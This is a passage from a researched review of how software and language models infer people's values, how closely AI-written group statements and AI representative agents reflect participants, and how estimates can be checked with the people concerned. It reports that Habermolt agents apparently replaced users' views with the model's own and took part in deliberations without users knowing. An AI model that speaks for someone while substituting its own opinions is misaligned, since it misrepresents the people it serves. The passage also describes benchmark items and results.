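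The profiles differed between relationships. Using only the value ratings, the software matched a conversation it had not seen before to the right relationship 36.8 percent of the time, compared with 23.0 percent by chance. Before seeing any results, participants also said in which of two relationships they showed more of a given value. Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the software 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The researchers asked only about the largest differences the software had found for each person, up to ten, so agreement on smaller ones is probably lower.

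The software's scores often reflected a group's topic or the person's role in it. One man scored high on achievement in a group whose members talked about finishing video games as fast as possible. Another, who led one student project and was an ordinary member of a second, scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in the project he led. These differences are real, but they reflect what each project required of him as well as his own priorities.

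Chat logs also leave things out. One participant texted his friends but phoned his father about anything important. Another's log contained religious and threatening language that came from a private joke about *The Exorcist*, and nobody could have known that from the text. A third said he valued achievement far more than his messages showed.

Koo and colleagues do not treat any of the profiles as more authentic than the others. The profile an assistant needs depends on its task. If a woman defers to her mother but argues freely with her colleagues, averaging the two profiles would describe her as moderately conformist, which is inaccurate for both relationships. An assistant drafting a message to her mother needs the profile of how she acts with her mother, while one helping her choose a career probably needs something closer to what the two profiles have in common.

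### Similar answers, different values

Even within one setting, a person's answer may not reveal the value behind it. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, built a dataset called Re³Culture with more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants responded to situations that touch on cultural values, such as family obligations, and stated which values took priority in each. The researchers found that similar answers could reflect different priorities. For instance, two people might both advise a friend to move back in with his parents, one out of duty and the other to save on rent, and their advice could differ if rents fell.

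People's general questionnaire profiles only weakly predicted the priorities they stated for particular situations, and those priorities could reverse from one topic to another. Within the same community, priorities were more alike across situations on the same topic. An estimate based on one family dilemma may therefore apply better to another family dilemma than to a dilemma at work. The comparison relies on people's stated priorities, so the doubts about stated reasons apply to it. Participants also worked only on questions they had rated as culturally important and distinctive, where values may matter more than in everyday chatbot requests.

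Outside readers cannot reliably supply the missing value. The five students who labelled 50 comments from the Dutch energy consultation barely agreed on the values in them. Dobrinoiu and colleagues also had them label emotions, where agreement was at chance level (a kappa of 0.004), and positive or negative tone, where it was slight (0.17). A language model's labels for someone's messages are another outside reading, and they can be consistent without matching the writer's own. Koo and colleagues decided against outside annotators partly because strangers would not know the history that gives private messages their meaning.

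### When a value and a surface feature coincide

The Deep Value Benchmark, the test with invented users described at the start, isolates this ambiguity. In one example, a user chooses between AI tools for reviewing contracts. The user always prefers a tool that avoids harming people and adapts to whoever is using it over one that corrects past errors and never adapts. A language model is shown 5, 20 or 40 such choices and must then predict whether the user would take a harm-avoiding tool that never adapts or an error-correcting tool that does.

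Ashkinaze and colleagues use the term "deep value generalisation rate" for the share of predictions that follow the value. They also tried asking the models to reason step by step, and telling them explicitly to go by the underlying value.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to follow the value | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 30% | 33% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 44% | 37% |
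| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 38% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 29% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 30% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 25% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 27% | 21% |

The results with explicit instructions are the strongest evidence against the models. With the ordinary prompt, neither prediction is a mistake, but when the models were told to follow the value, there was a right answer, and they still missed it two times in three. They did well in a different task, where the researchers named the values and the models only had to match them to the options. The models therefore seem to have trouble working out which value explains a series of choices. Showing them 40 examples instead of 5 made no difference, as one would expect when every example pairs the same value with the same feature.

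The models followed tradition most often, in 51 percent of cases, although the model in the chat study underestimated it. The two results are compatible because every example in the benchmark displays the value, while people chatting with Day may seldom have brought it up. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models were more likely to follow values they rated as distinctive and unpopular, so models may readily detect tradition when it appears but omit it when it doesn't.

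Human participants picked the matching option 91 percent of the time when the researchers told them which value a user cared about, but this doesn't show what people would infer from the examples alone. They might also go by the more visible feature. The models' rates should not be taken to describe today's systems, because all nine models date from 2024 and 2025. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family, so size alone did not fix the problem, but today's systems differ from these in much more than size.

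### How well questionnaire scores match choices

A questionnaire is a doubtful standard if people's scores have little relation to what they choose. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave Americans the 40-item version, then about 110 dilemmas from Reddit. For each dilemma, language models had written four possible actions, each meant to express a different value. Among the 47 people who passed enough attention checks, questionnaire scores and choices correlated at only 0.41.

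This figure appears to compare the group's average questionnaire score for each of the ten values with how often the group chose the actions written for that value. It therefore doesn't measure how well one woman's scores predict her own choices. With only ten points, the 95 percent confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.8 by the usual formula.

The averages also depend on how attractive the written actions were. If the benevolent action is usually the most sensible advice, people with all kinds of profiles will pick it. This may well have happened, since the group's average choices correlated at 0.99 with those of ten language models, even though individuals differed widely.

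If questionnaire scores and choices correlate at only 0.41, an estimate that reproduced the questionnaire perfectly would also correlate with the choices at only 0.41. An estimate based on someone's conduct might predict her later conduct better than her questionnaire does, but researchers who scored it against the questionnaire would count the differences as errors.

People's own inconsistency sets a firmer limit. Five dilemmas appeared twice with the options reordered, and participants gave the same answer 69.4 percent of the time. Suppose a person gives her usual answer with probability $p$ and otherwise picks evenly among the other three options. Two askings then agree with probability

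$$p^2+\frac{(1-p)^2}{3}=0.694$$

which makes $p$ about 0.83. So even someone who knew every participant's usual answer would predict a single choice correctly no more than about 83 percent of the time. The true ceiling is lower if some people waver much more than others, or if participants remembered their first answers and repeated them.

### Advice that shares a person's reasons or her decision

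An estimate could also predict a decision correctly but attribute it to the wrong value. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people mind this in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They gave 121 people the 21-item questionnaire and then eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. If a participant scored higher on benevolence than on achievement, the researchers assumed that she would choose the party and that benevolence would be her reason.

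| What the adviser shares with her | Advice in this example | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go, because being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go, because it shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

Participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared only their reasons. They chose the first two advisers, which made the same recommendation for different reasons, about equally often. Shared reasons therefore made a difference only when they came with the opposite recommendation, which counts against reading the first result as evidence that people care more about shared values than about shared conclusions. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative argued from values they hold.

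A simpler explanation is possible, because the researchers inferred each participant's decision from her questionnaire scores and did not ask what she would do. Such scores may match choices only loosely, so many people who scored higher on benevolence may have wanted to stay home all along. For them, the third adviser's advice would have matched both their decision and their reasons, and let them take the convenient option with a clear conscience. The preference for this adviser seemed stronger in dilemmas that set concern for others against personal success, which fits this explanation. Asking participants what they would do before showing them any advice would help to test it.

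The preference faded when participants chose advisers for new tasks and could also refuse all three. They refused all three in 12 percent of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27 percent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 percent when it would act on their behalf. People whose questionnaire scores showed stronger priorities were more likely to refuse advice and drafts. The tasks were hypothetical, but the refusals suggest that people would not let an AI agent speak for them in a group just because it closely matched their measured values.

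## Group deliberation: how well AI summaries and AI representatives reflect participants

In a group discussion, an AI system can condense what participants say into a summary or joint statement, or it can argue and vote on their behalf. Both require estimating what each person would accept. Mistakes in these estimates are harder to notice than mistakes software makes when it infers one person's values from her chats, because a resident who reads her town's joint statement never sees the estimate of her own views behind it.

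### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The best-known system for condensing opinions is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in the United Kingdom on groups of about five people. Each question went through these steps:

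1. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion in private, for instance on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model reads each member's opinion next to each draft and predicts how much that member would agree. This gives every member a predicted ranking of the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, to select the statements it shows the group. The members then rank these themselves.
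5. Each member criticises the winning statement in private. The system uses the critiques to draft and score revised statements, and the members rank those too.
6. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The election rule stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five members prefer a cautious statement to a bold one, but the system has drafted two slightly different versions of the cautious one. If only first choices counted, the cautious versions might split their three votes two to one, and the bold statement would tie for first place with its two votes. In a head-to-head comparison, either cautious version beats the bold one by three to two.

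The main result is two years old and comes from Chinchilla, a language model that was already dated at the time. In 75 groups, the researchers made one member the mediator and promised that person a bonus for each of their statements the group preferred. The other members preferred the model's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, and this comparison left out the critiques. In other groups, 64 to 68 percent of participants preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the first one. They might have been rewarding their own effort, so the researchers had 245 other people write critiques and then compare statements that used the critiques with statements that ignored them. These participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

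Agreement within groups also grew by about eight percentage points on average, measured as the difference between the shares of members on each side of an issue. When 372 other people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, agreement didn't change.

These experiments score a statement by how the participants themselves judge it. That is the right test of whether people accept the statement, but a weaker test of whether it reflects them, because a person can accept a compromise that leaves out what matters most to her.

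### How much of a minority view survives

To test whether group statements underweighted minority opinions, Tessler and colleagues used software to place every opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree". Where members disagreed, the minority made up 29 percent of the group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching its share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements.

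Proportional weight still leaves the minority further from the result than the majority. If the majority's position is 1 and the minority's is 0, a statement that gives the minority a weight of 0.29 sits at 0.71, which is 0.29 away from the majority and 0.71 away from the minority. The revision moves it only to 0.64. This may be as fair as possible for a joint position, but a summary can report the minority's view in full without taking anything from the majority.

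*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) presents a benchmark for summaries of much larger groups. The researchers collected opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions, 3,000 in all, and had five language models write 750 summaries of them. Then 4,500 other people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions, rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, among other criteria, and compared it with a second summary. Their ratings therefore measure whether a summary covers the views of people whose opinions were not used to write it. The researchers did not ask the original contributors whether they recognised their own opinions in the summaries.

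The researchers trained a small model on 3,600 of these judgements to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. On the remaining judgements, its predictions correlated with people's answers at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose chatbot. The researchers then used this judge model to score summaries by 18 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, against every opinion each summary was based on.

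GPT-5-mini had the highest average score, 0.622 out of 1, across four qualities (representativeness, informativeness, neutrality and suitability for policy use). GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 followed within 0.01, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, came last with 0.550. The order of the top four means little. People had also rated five of the models. On representativeness alone, the judge model's ranking of those five had a correlation of 0.60 with people's ranking, and about one random ranking in six would do at least as well. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and levelled off after that.

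The summaries were less representative of people with minority views. The researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two topics, tariffs and how AI changes people's lives, and asked contributors whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. For people who said yes, summaries scored up to 0.08 lower on representativeness on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. The researchers also used software to identify opinions with unusual content, and these scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Groups picked at random differed by no more than 0.002.

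These numbers look small because the researchers stretched their scale to fit the comparisons between summaries. One point on the raters' five-point scale equals only 0.125 on the stretched scale, so a gap of 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point. That is slightly more than the difference in overall score between the best and worst models, so choosing a better model would probably not close the gap.

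Fewer than one in ten of the people in either minority group belonged to both, and the summaries may have underrepresented the two groups for different reasons. Many who felt they were in the minority had written something hesitant, such as that it was too early to judge the tariffs, which left little to summarize. One of the unusual opinions was that tariffs help restart conversations about race. A model looking for common themes will drop a remark like that, and only a participant who could trace her own comment through to the summary would notice.

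### Agents that speak for a person

Most research on AI representatives builds them from something other than a person's own words. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used people's choices between policies. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers picked the policy they preferred from random pairs, drawn from 67 policies in the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on some of these choices and on the volunteers' details, such as age and political orientation, then tested the models on choices they hadn't seen. The models tended to predict these choices better than a rule assuming that left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always choose Bolsonaro's.

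The person's own later choices are a good standard for judging an agent that will vote for her. But an agent can easily do better than the rule for anyone whose views cross party lines.

Gudiño-Rosero connected each Swiss legislator's agent to a map of the legislator's record on a topic, including speeches and votes. Agents from the same party then deliberated, and Gudiño-Rosero tested whether their joint statements covered more of the views within the party than its official communications did. A statement could pass this test even if an agent expressed a view its legislator didn't hold, as long as a colleague held it.

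Habermolt, a public website, comes closest to building an agent from what someone says. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she chooses, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion in her name, ranks the statements other agents have proposed, and may propose one itself. The site then uses all the rankings to pick a winning statement, by the same kind of election as the Habermas Machine. The user can edit anything her agent has written, but the deliberation can take place without her knowing.

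The evidence on how well these agents match their users is indirect. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than opinions written after an interview on the specific topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own view was replacing the user's. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview on a topic may have more distinctive views about it anyway.

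Low and colleagues also had two language models judge whether Habermolt's winning statements represented the agents better than a statement written in one step from all the opinions. One model chose Habermolt's statement in 62 percent of the cases where it gave a consistent answer, and the other in 93 percent. Both models worked from the agent's notes and opinion, so they could not detect when an agent had misunderstood its user.

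Users could have caught such errors, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. When a user revised an opinion, the site could not distinguish a correction of the agent's error from a change of mind.

### Simulated citizens and a real panel

Some researchers simulate a whole public. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) created 640 simulated Korean citizens with detailed profiles based on census data and asked them eight policy questions from national surveys. With the main model, GPT-6-sol, the simulated share choosing each answer differed from the real share by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. When one group favoured a policy more than another in the surveys, the simulated groups differed in the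 same direction in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

The researchers then tried to reproduce a 2017 South Korean citizens' panel that deliberated on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey, using each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. In a separate condition, each agent spoke for three rounds without seeing what the others said.

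| Share for resuming, among those who took a side | Real panel | Agents, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |
| After speaking alone instead | – | 27.9% to 48.6% |

With all six models, most agents ended up in favour of stopping construction, whereas the real panel favoured resuming it. The agents reached much the same positions whether they debated or spoke alone, so most of their changes of position did not come from hearing one another. They were also less likely to change sides when an argument was attributed to "another participant" than when the same argument had no stated source.

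Five facts about a person are not much to build an agent from, and an agent built from a long interview might do better. The real panel also had three days with experts and moderators. But better profiles wouldn't necessarily fix the problem shown by the speaking-alone condition, because an agent can represent its user's views accurately and still not respond to other people's arguments as she would.

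### Approval and deliberation

Flechtner (2026) objects in *The Deliberative Deficit* that the Habermas Machine's success shows only that it writes statements people rank highly. On the theory of deliberation Flechtner follows, a group has deliberated well when its members come to share an understanding of which considerations support which policies, even if they still disagree about what to do. A cleverly worded statement could win everyone's approval even if no member had understood another's reasons.

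This shared understanding can be measured. Before and after a discussion, participants rate a list of considerations and rank a few policies. The Deliberative Reason Index then compares every pair of participants:

$$\mathrm{DRI}=1-\frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)}\left|\rho(C_i,C_j)-\rho(P_i,P_j)\right|$$

Here $\rho(C_i,C_j)$ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the considerations, $\rho(P_i,P_j)$ is the correlation between their policy rankings, and $n_p$ is the number of pairs. If two residents largely agree about the considerations (0.8) but hardly at all about the policies (0.2), their index is $1-2\times 0.6=-0.2$. If discussion raises their policy correlation to 0.7, the index rises to 0.8. Two people with correlations of −0.5 on both score the maximum of 1, because they disagree about the policies as much as they disagree about the considerations.

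In twelve citizens' assemblies with 407 participants, the index rose by 0.099 on average. In groups of five AI agents discussing the same topics, it rose by only about 0.029, even with instructions on how to deliberate, and the agents began with about a third of the human groups' diversity of views. This is a further reason not to let agents deliberate in people's place. It matters less for the Habermas Machine, where people supply the opinions and critiques. Flechtner considers the 2024 result open to more than one explanation but does not call it wrong.

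The system's developers concede part of the objection. Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" in a conversation reported in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives their best answer, which is that common ground consists of what people accept for the sake of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. The statement is a draft for people to criticise, revise or reject, and it can record where they disagree. Members may also be franker than they would be face to face, because they write in private. Participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never felt pressured to adopt one.

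This answer works if an organiser uses the statement to open a debate, but not if a council publishes it as the considered view of its residents. The experiments don't settle the matter either. The group statement brought people together, while reading one another's opinions did not. The statement may have helped them understand the other side, or it may have been persuasive. Giving the participants the Deliberative Reason Index survey before and after would help distinguish between these explanations.

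### Whether discussion reveals values or forms them

People change their positions in discussion. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent after a session with the Habermas Machine, while views on Brexit did not change. An analyst who had estimated these people's values beforehand would have to decide whether the estimates were wrong.

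Suppose the resident ranks thrift first in a questionnaire and opposes the solar subsidy, then supports it after an evening's discussion. At least four things could explain the change.

- She learned that the panels pay for themselves. She still values thrift most, and the estimate was right.
- She had always cared more about fairness to tenants, but nothing in the questionnaire brought it to mind. The estimate was wrong.
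- She had never thought about tenants, and the discussion gave her a reason that she now stands by. The estimate was right when the analyst made it and is now out of date.
- She went along with the room and will change back next week.

Kenter, Reed and Fazey (2016) describe the third case in *The Deliberative Value Formation Model*, which they developed for environmental decisions. They distinguish transcendental values, the broad principles a person holds across situations, from contextual values, the person's judgements of how much a particular thing matters. When the subject is complex or unfamiliar, people often begin deliberating without contextual values. They form them by taking in information, recalling their broad principles, hearing other people's, and working out what these principles imply for the subject. The values they form depend on how the discussion goes, including who takes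 part and who dominates. Their broad principles can change too, though this probably takes longer.

The political scientist Simon Niemeyer defends the other view in *The Emancipatory Effect of Deliberation* (2011), a study of two small citizens' forums in Australia. He concludes that public debate had drawn participants' attention to a few symbolically powerful issues, and that discussion brought their policy preferences back in line with what they already cared about. If he is right, an estimate of their values based on their earlier preferences would have been wrong, because those preferences did not reflect what they cared about.

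The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A contextual value is closer to a preference than to a value in the sense of a standing reason, so both accounts are compatible with the resident's broad principles usually staying the same throughout the evening. They differ on whether those principles already implied an answer on solar panels, which she only had to find, or left several answers open until she settled on one through the discussion.

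Before-and-after surveys give each side some support. On three of the topics in Flechtner's data, participants' policy rankings became more alike (their average correlation rose by 0.104), and so did their ratings of the considerations (by 0.077). Flechtner takes this to mean that participants adjust their preferences to fit considerations they share, as Niemeyer would expect. But agreement on the considerations rose nearly as much, and the list of considerations mixes values with opinions and beliefs about facts, so a changed rating could reflect a new value or new information.

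The table above, in which the Shin-Kori panel looks stable, leaves out people who had not taken a side. Their share fell from about 36 percent in the first survey to about 3 percent in the last, according to the committee that ran the poll. These people had no earlier position to get wrong, which fits Kenter and colleagues' account, although a defender of Niemeyer could say that they needed the three days to work out which side their values supported.

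One result from the Habermas Machine experiments suggests that a group statement can help people discover what they already think. Participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion on 67 percent of occasions, and that their view had not changed on 60 percent. They must therefore have given both answers in at least 27 percent of cases, where they felt that the group's words captured what they had thought all along. They may have been right, but the choice-blindness experiments give a reason for doubt, because participants there also accepted as their own a position they had not chosen.

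Follow-ups months later can help rule out the fourth possibility, that people merely went along with the group. The best-known follow-up is of America in One Room, a 2019 event at which more than 500 registered voters discussed five national issues over a weekend. Fishkin and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that about a year later the participants' voting intentions and behaviour still differed from those of a control group. They attribute this to greater political engagement, so the result shows that the weekend had a lasting effect but not that it changed anyone's values. Even if a change in values did last, we could not tell from this whether people had discovered those values or newly formed them, because both kinds should endure.

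Evidence from before the discussion would be more useful. If the resident now puts fairness to tenants first and has given money to a tenants' association for years, the questionnaire probably missed this value. If nothing she did or said earlier suggests concern for tenants, the value is more likely to be new. Researchers could collect this evidence in advance, measure beliefs about the facts separately from values, and survey a control group that received the same information without discussing it.

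The distinction matters in practice for agents like Habermolt's. If discussion only uncovers what people already hold, a thorough enough interview could in principle let an agent reach the conclusion its user would have reached. If discussion forms values, the agent can at best guess what the user would have come to care about, and the user misses the experience that would have formed those values. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues on similar grounds that AI should help citizens deliberate rather than do it for them, because preference change, empathy and mutual justification require people to take part themselves.

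## Methods for checking and correcting a value estimate with the person concerned

The resident who voted for the solar subsidy could quickly clarify part of the estimate of her values, because she knows whether she wrote "sustainable" to mean clean or affordable. She is less reliable about why she voted yes, and if she had no view beforehand, asking her may lead her to form one. Checking the estimate with her can therefore fix one source of divergence and leave another in place.

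### Guided self-reflection

In their 2023 framework for value inference, Liscio and colleagues propose a software agent that helps each participant in a consultation check the estimate of her values. It asks about specific actions, such as why she upvoted a comment, because people often can't say how they rank their values except in a concrete situation. It can also show her which values it found in her arguments and explain how it turned them into a ranking. Participants would have a formal channel for disputing the result, and the software would not change its list of values or how it interprets comments without involving them.

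Such questions work best for correcting misread words, because a writer knows what she meant. They also help when she has written too little to support any estimate. They are less useful for finding out what drove a choice, since people in the choice-blindness experiments readily explained choices they had not made.

Liscio and colleagues have not tested the agent. The nearest evidence is the Bluesky experiment with guided interviews, which suggests that people answering good questions mention things they would otherwise omit. Liscio and colleagues also have not settled when the agent should stop asking. They compare this to interview research, where researchers stop once new material no longer changes the findings, but Liscio and colleagues would also consider whether participants approve of the result.

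### Moral graph elicitation

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) use a chatbot to help people put a value into words. They consider one-word values too vague, because two people who both value honesty may pay attention to different things when they try to be honest. They define a value by what a person attends to when choosing, leaving out whatever is only a means to an end. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open, which is only a means to an end, and that it is intimate enough for a real conversation, which reflects her values.

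Five hundred Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, tried the method. Each picked one of three questions that a user might ask an AI system, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and told a chatbot running on GPT-4 what the AI should consider in its answer. When participants offered a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good thing it protected, when they had last acted on it, or whom they admired for living by it. The chatbot then wrote a "values card" listing what to pay attention to, which participants could edit until they were satisfied.

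Participants also read three stories written by GPT-4. In each, an imaginary person moves from one participant's value to another's, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. Where a majority said yes, the software drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The software ranks the values by both direct and indirect support, so if people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the votes for A also raise D's ranking.

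The interview can correct misread words and uncover the concern that leads someone to repeat a slogan. The votes on wisdom help combine many people's values into one guide for an AI system, but they can't show whether a card fits the person who made it.

Ninety-seven percent of participants ended up with a card, and the median time for the whole process was 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1 percent felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their value's final position in the graph was fair. They also rated the process higher than similar samples rated two exercises on Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's comments.

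But participants were judging cards that a chatbot had just written for them. Klingefjord and colleagues also asked participants which of several cards would be wise to follow for the question they had picked. Participants chose 38.2 percent of the cards written for that question and 38.3 percent of the cards written for other questions. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. It could also mean that many cards are agreeable enough to suit almost any situation, although participants rejected more than 60 percent of them.

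### Algorithms as partners in reflection

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, want software to help people reach the decisions they would make after careful thought. They borrow the term "reflective equilibrium" from the philosopher John Rawls, and use it for what someone would choose if she had carefully processed all the information available at the time. If $D(X)$ is what a person in circumstances $X$ chooses and $D^*(X)$ is what she would choose in reflective equilibrium, her error is

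$$\varepsilon(X)=D(X)-D^*(X)$$

Suppose two workers each save 3 percent of their pay. If they thought it through, one would save 8 percent, and the other, who is about to lose his home, would save nothing. She saves 5 percentage points too little and he saves 3 too much, so a scheme that raises everyone's savings helps her and harms him. An analyst who infers their values from their choices assumes that neither is making a mistake. Ludwig and colleagues propose software that would go through the decision with each worker, explaining the options, supplying forecasts such as the risk of losing a job, and pointing out common fallacies. The software would mainly address mistakes in choosing, which an estimator with the wrong behavioural model would treat as preferences.

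Ludwig and colleagues' main example is a savings programme with a human adviser. Of 315 employees, 286 wanted the advice. Among those who met the adviser, 28 percent raised their savings at once, 56 percent chose to start at their next pay rise and 16 percent made no change. The results show that people want such help and use it in different ways, but they do not show that people ended up closer to their considered judgement. Ludwig and colleagues have not tested software that helps people work out their values.

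To test whether a person has reached reflective equilibrium, they suggest giving a small random sample of users other framings and suggestions and seeing who changes their decision. They call this test imperfect. It would probably catch the student whose ranking of two bets depended on how the researchers asked. But a person can stick to a decision out of stubbornness, or because she makes the same mistake however the question is framed. A changed decision is therefore more informative than an unchanged one.

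Ludwig and colleagues add that the person need not do the reflecting herself, as long as the decision is the one she would have reached by reflecting. That may be fine for a savings plan. But a council that wants to say its residents endorse a value cannot delegate the reflection to software, because residents have to do the endorsing themselves.

### Tracing and contesting a summary

A resident may also want to know how her comment was used when software merged it with everyone else's. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), every clause of a group statement is linked to the comments behind it, so she can ask what her comment influenced or why a clause is there.

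Software can find likely links by comparing the wording of clauses and comments, but a clause may resemble a comment without coming from it. Zaghouani therefore adds a "knockout" test, in which the software removes a comment, writes the clause again and checks how much the clause changes. But if ten residents made the same point, removing any one of their comments may change nothing, and each resident will seem to have had no influence.

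Participants can challenge up to three clauses per round, or nearly five if they belong to a small group. In an invented example, 12 of 200 people discussing city transport ask for wheelchair-accessible vehicles, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". One of the 12 challenges the clause, the software offers three new versions, and she picks one.

This procedure can correct misread words and restore points that a summary has dropped. It checks what happened to her comment but not why she made it, so it would miss a stated reason that did not drive her vote. Zaghouani presents a framework but no results, and proposes a trial with about 750 people in which some groups would not have the links or the challenges, to show which part helps. People may also not use such tools, just as few Habermolt users revised what their agents had written.

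### When "yes, that's me" is wrong

All these methods rely at some point on the person's own verdict, which can be misleading, as a classroom demonstration shows. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their hobbies, hopes and ambitions. A week later, he gave each student a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches were identical, and most of the 13 statements came from a newsstand astrology book.

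On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements. Of the 39 students, 34 rated the sketch 4 or 5 out of 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still rated the questionnaire behind it 4 out of 5.

Psychologists call this tendency to accept vague profiles as personal the Forer effect or the Barnum effect. The students may have been right about themselves, since the statement "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", which thirty-eight of them accepted, is true of most people. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, point out that people accept such statements because the statements fit and there is nothing to compare them with. A value estimate is meant to identify what matters more to this person than to others, or more to her than her other values.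 Her agreement that she cares about fairness doesn't confirm either comparison.

Value profiles seem especially prone to the effect because most values sound flattering. Dickson and Kelly's review found that people accept a profile more readily when it is flattering and when someone tells them it was made for them. It made little difference whether a computer or a person had supposedly produced the profile. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) reported that people generally found fictitious predictions about their behaviour convincing when these supposedly came from an AI system.

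A made-up case shows how little a "yes" can be worth. Suppose 85 percent of people accept their own profile and 70 percent accept a stranger's. An analyst thinks it equally likely that the resident's profile describes her or that it fits her no better than a stranger's would. If she accepts it, the probability that it describes her rises from 50 percent to only

$$\frac{0.85}{0.85+0.70}\approx 0.55$$

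The analyst would learn more from a refusal, because it lowers the probability to $0.15/(0.15+0.30)$, or about 33 percent. Acceptance is also more informative when the profile's statements are specific. If only 20 percent of people would accept a stranger's profile, because it contains statements like "You would pay €10 more a month to keep wind turbines out of view", her acceptance raises the probability to 81 percent.

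Forer similarly warned that overall verdicts on a profile mislead more than verdicts on single statements. The finding that 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented by moral graph elicitation is hard to interpret for the same reason, because nobody knows how many would have felt well represented by a card based on someone else's interview.

### Decoys and blind comparison

One remedy is a blind comparison, in which a person sees two unlabelled profiles, her own and a decoy, and picks the one that fits her better. Wyman and Vyse (2008), in *Science versus the stars*, did this with 52 students. The students couldn't pick out their own astrological profile, but they did better than chance with profiles from a standard personality questionnaire. According to Pocketmags' *Why Are Millennials Turning to Astrology?*, 79 percent chose the right personality profile. If the students either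 recognised their profile or guessed, about 58 percent recognised it, because half of the other 42 percent would have guessed right.

If someone doesn't recognise their own profile, that doesn't prove it is wrong. In Carlson's *Double-Blind Test of Astrology*, participants could not pick out their own horoscopes or their own results from an established personality inventory. In experiments that Dickson and Kelly describe, students had to tell their real profile from one with all the scores reversed. Advanced students could do so reliably, but second-year students managed it in only one of two experiments. This may be partly because profiles are hard to read, so asking people to check plain sentences is probably a better test than showing them a chart of 19 values.

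A decoy that reverses the estimated profile is easy to reject, and rejecting it shows only that the estimate is roughly right. A decoy taken from someone with similar values may be too hard to tell apart from the estimate. If a council needs to know whether the resident puts thrift above the environment, the most useful decoy swaps the ranking of those two values and keeps the rest the same.

Yun and colleagues compared the AI's chart with the person's own chart. Both could have been partly right, so including a stranger's chart would have made the comparison more informative.

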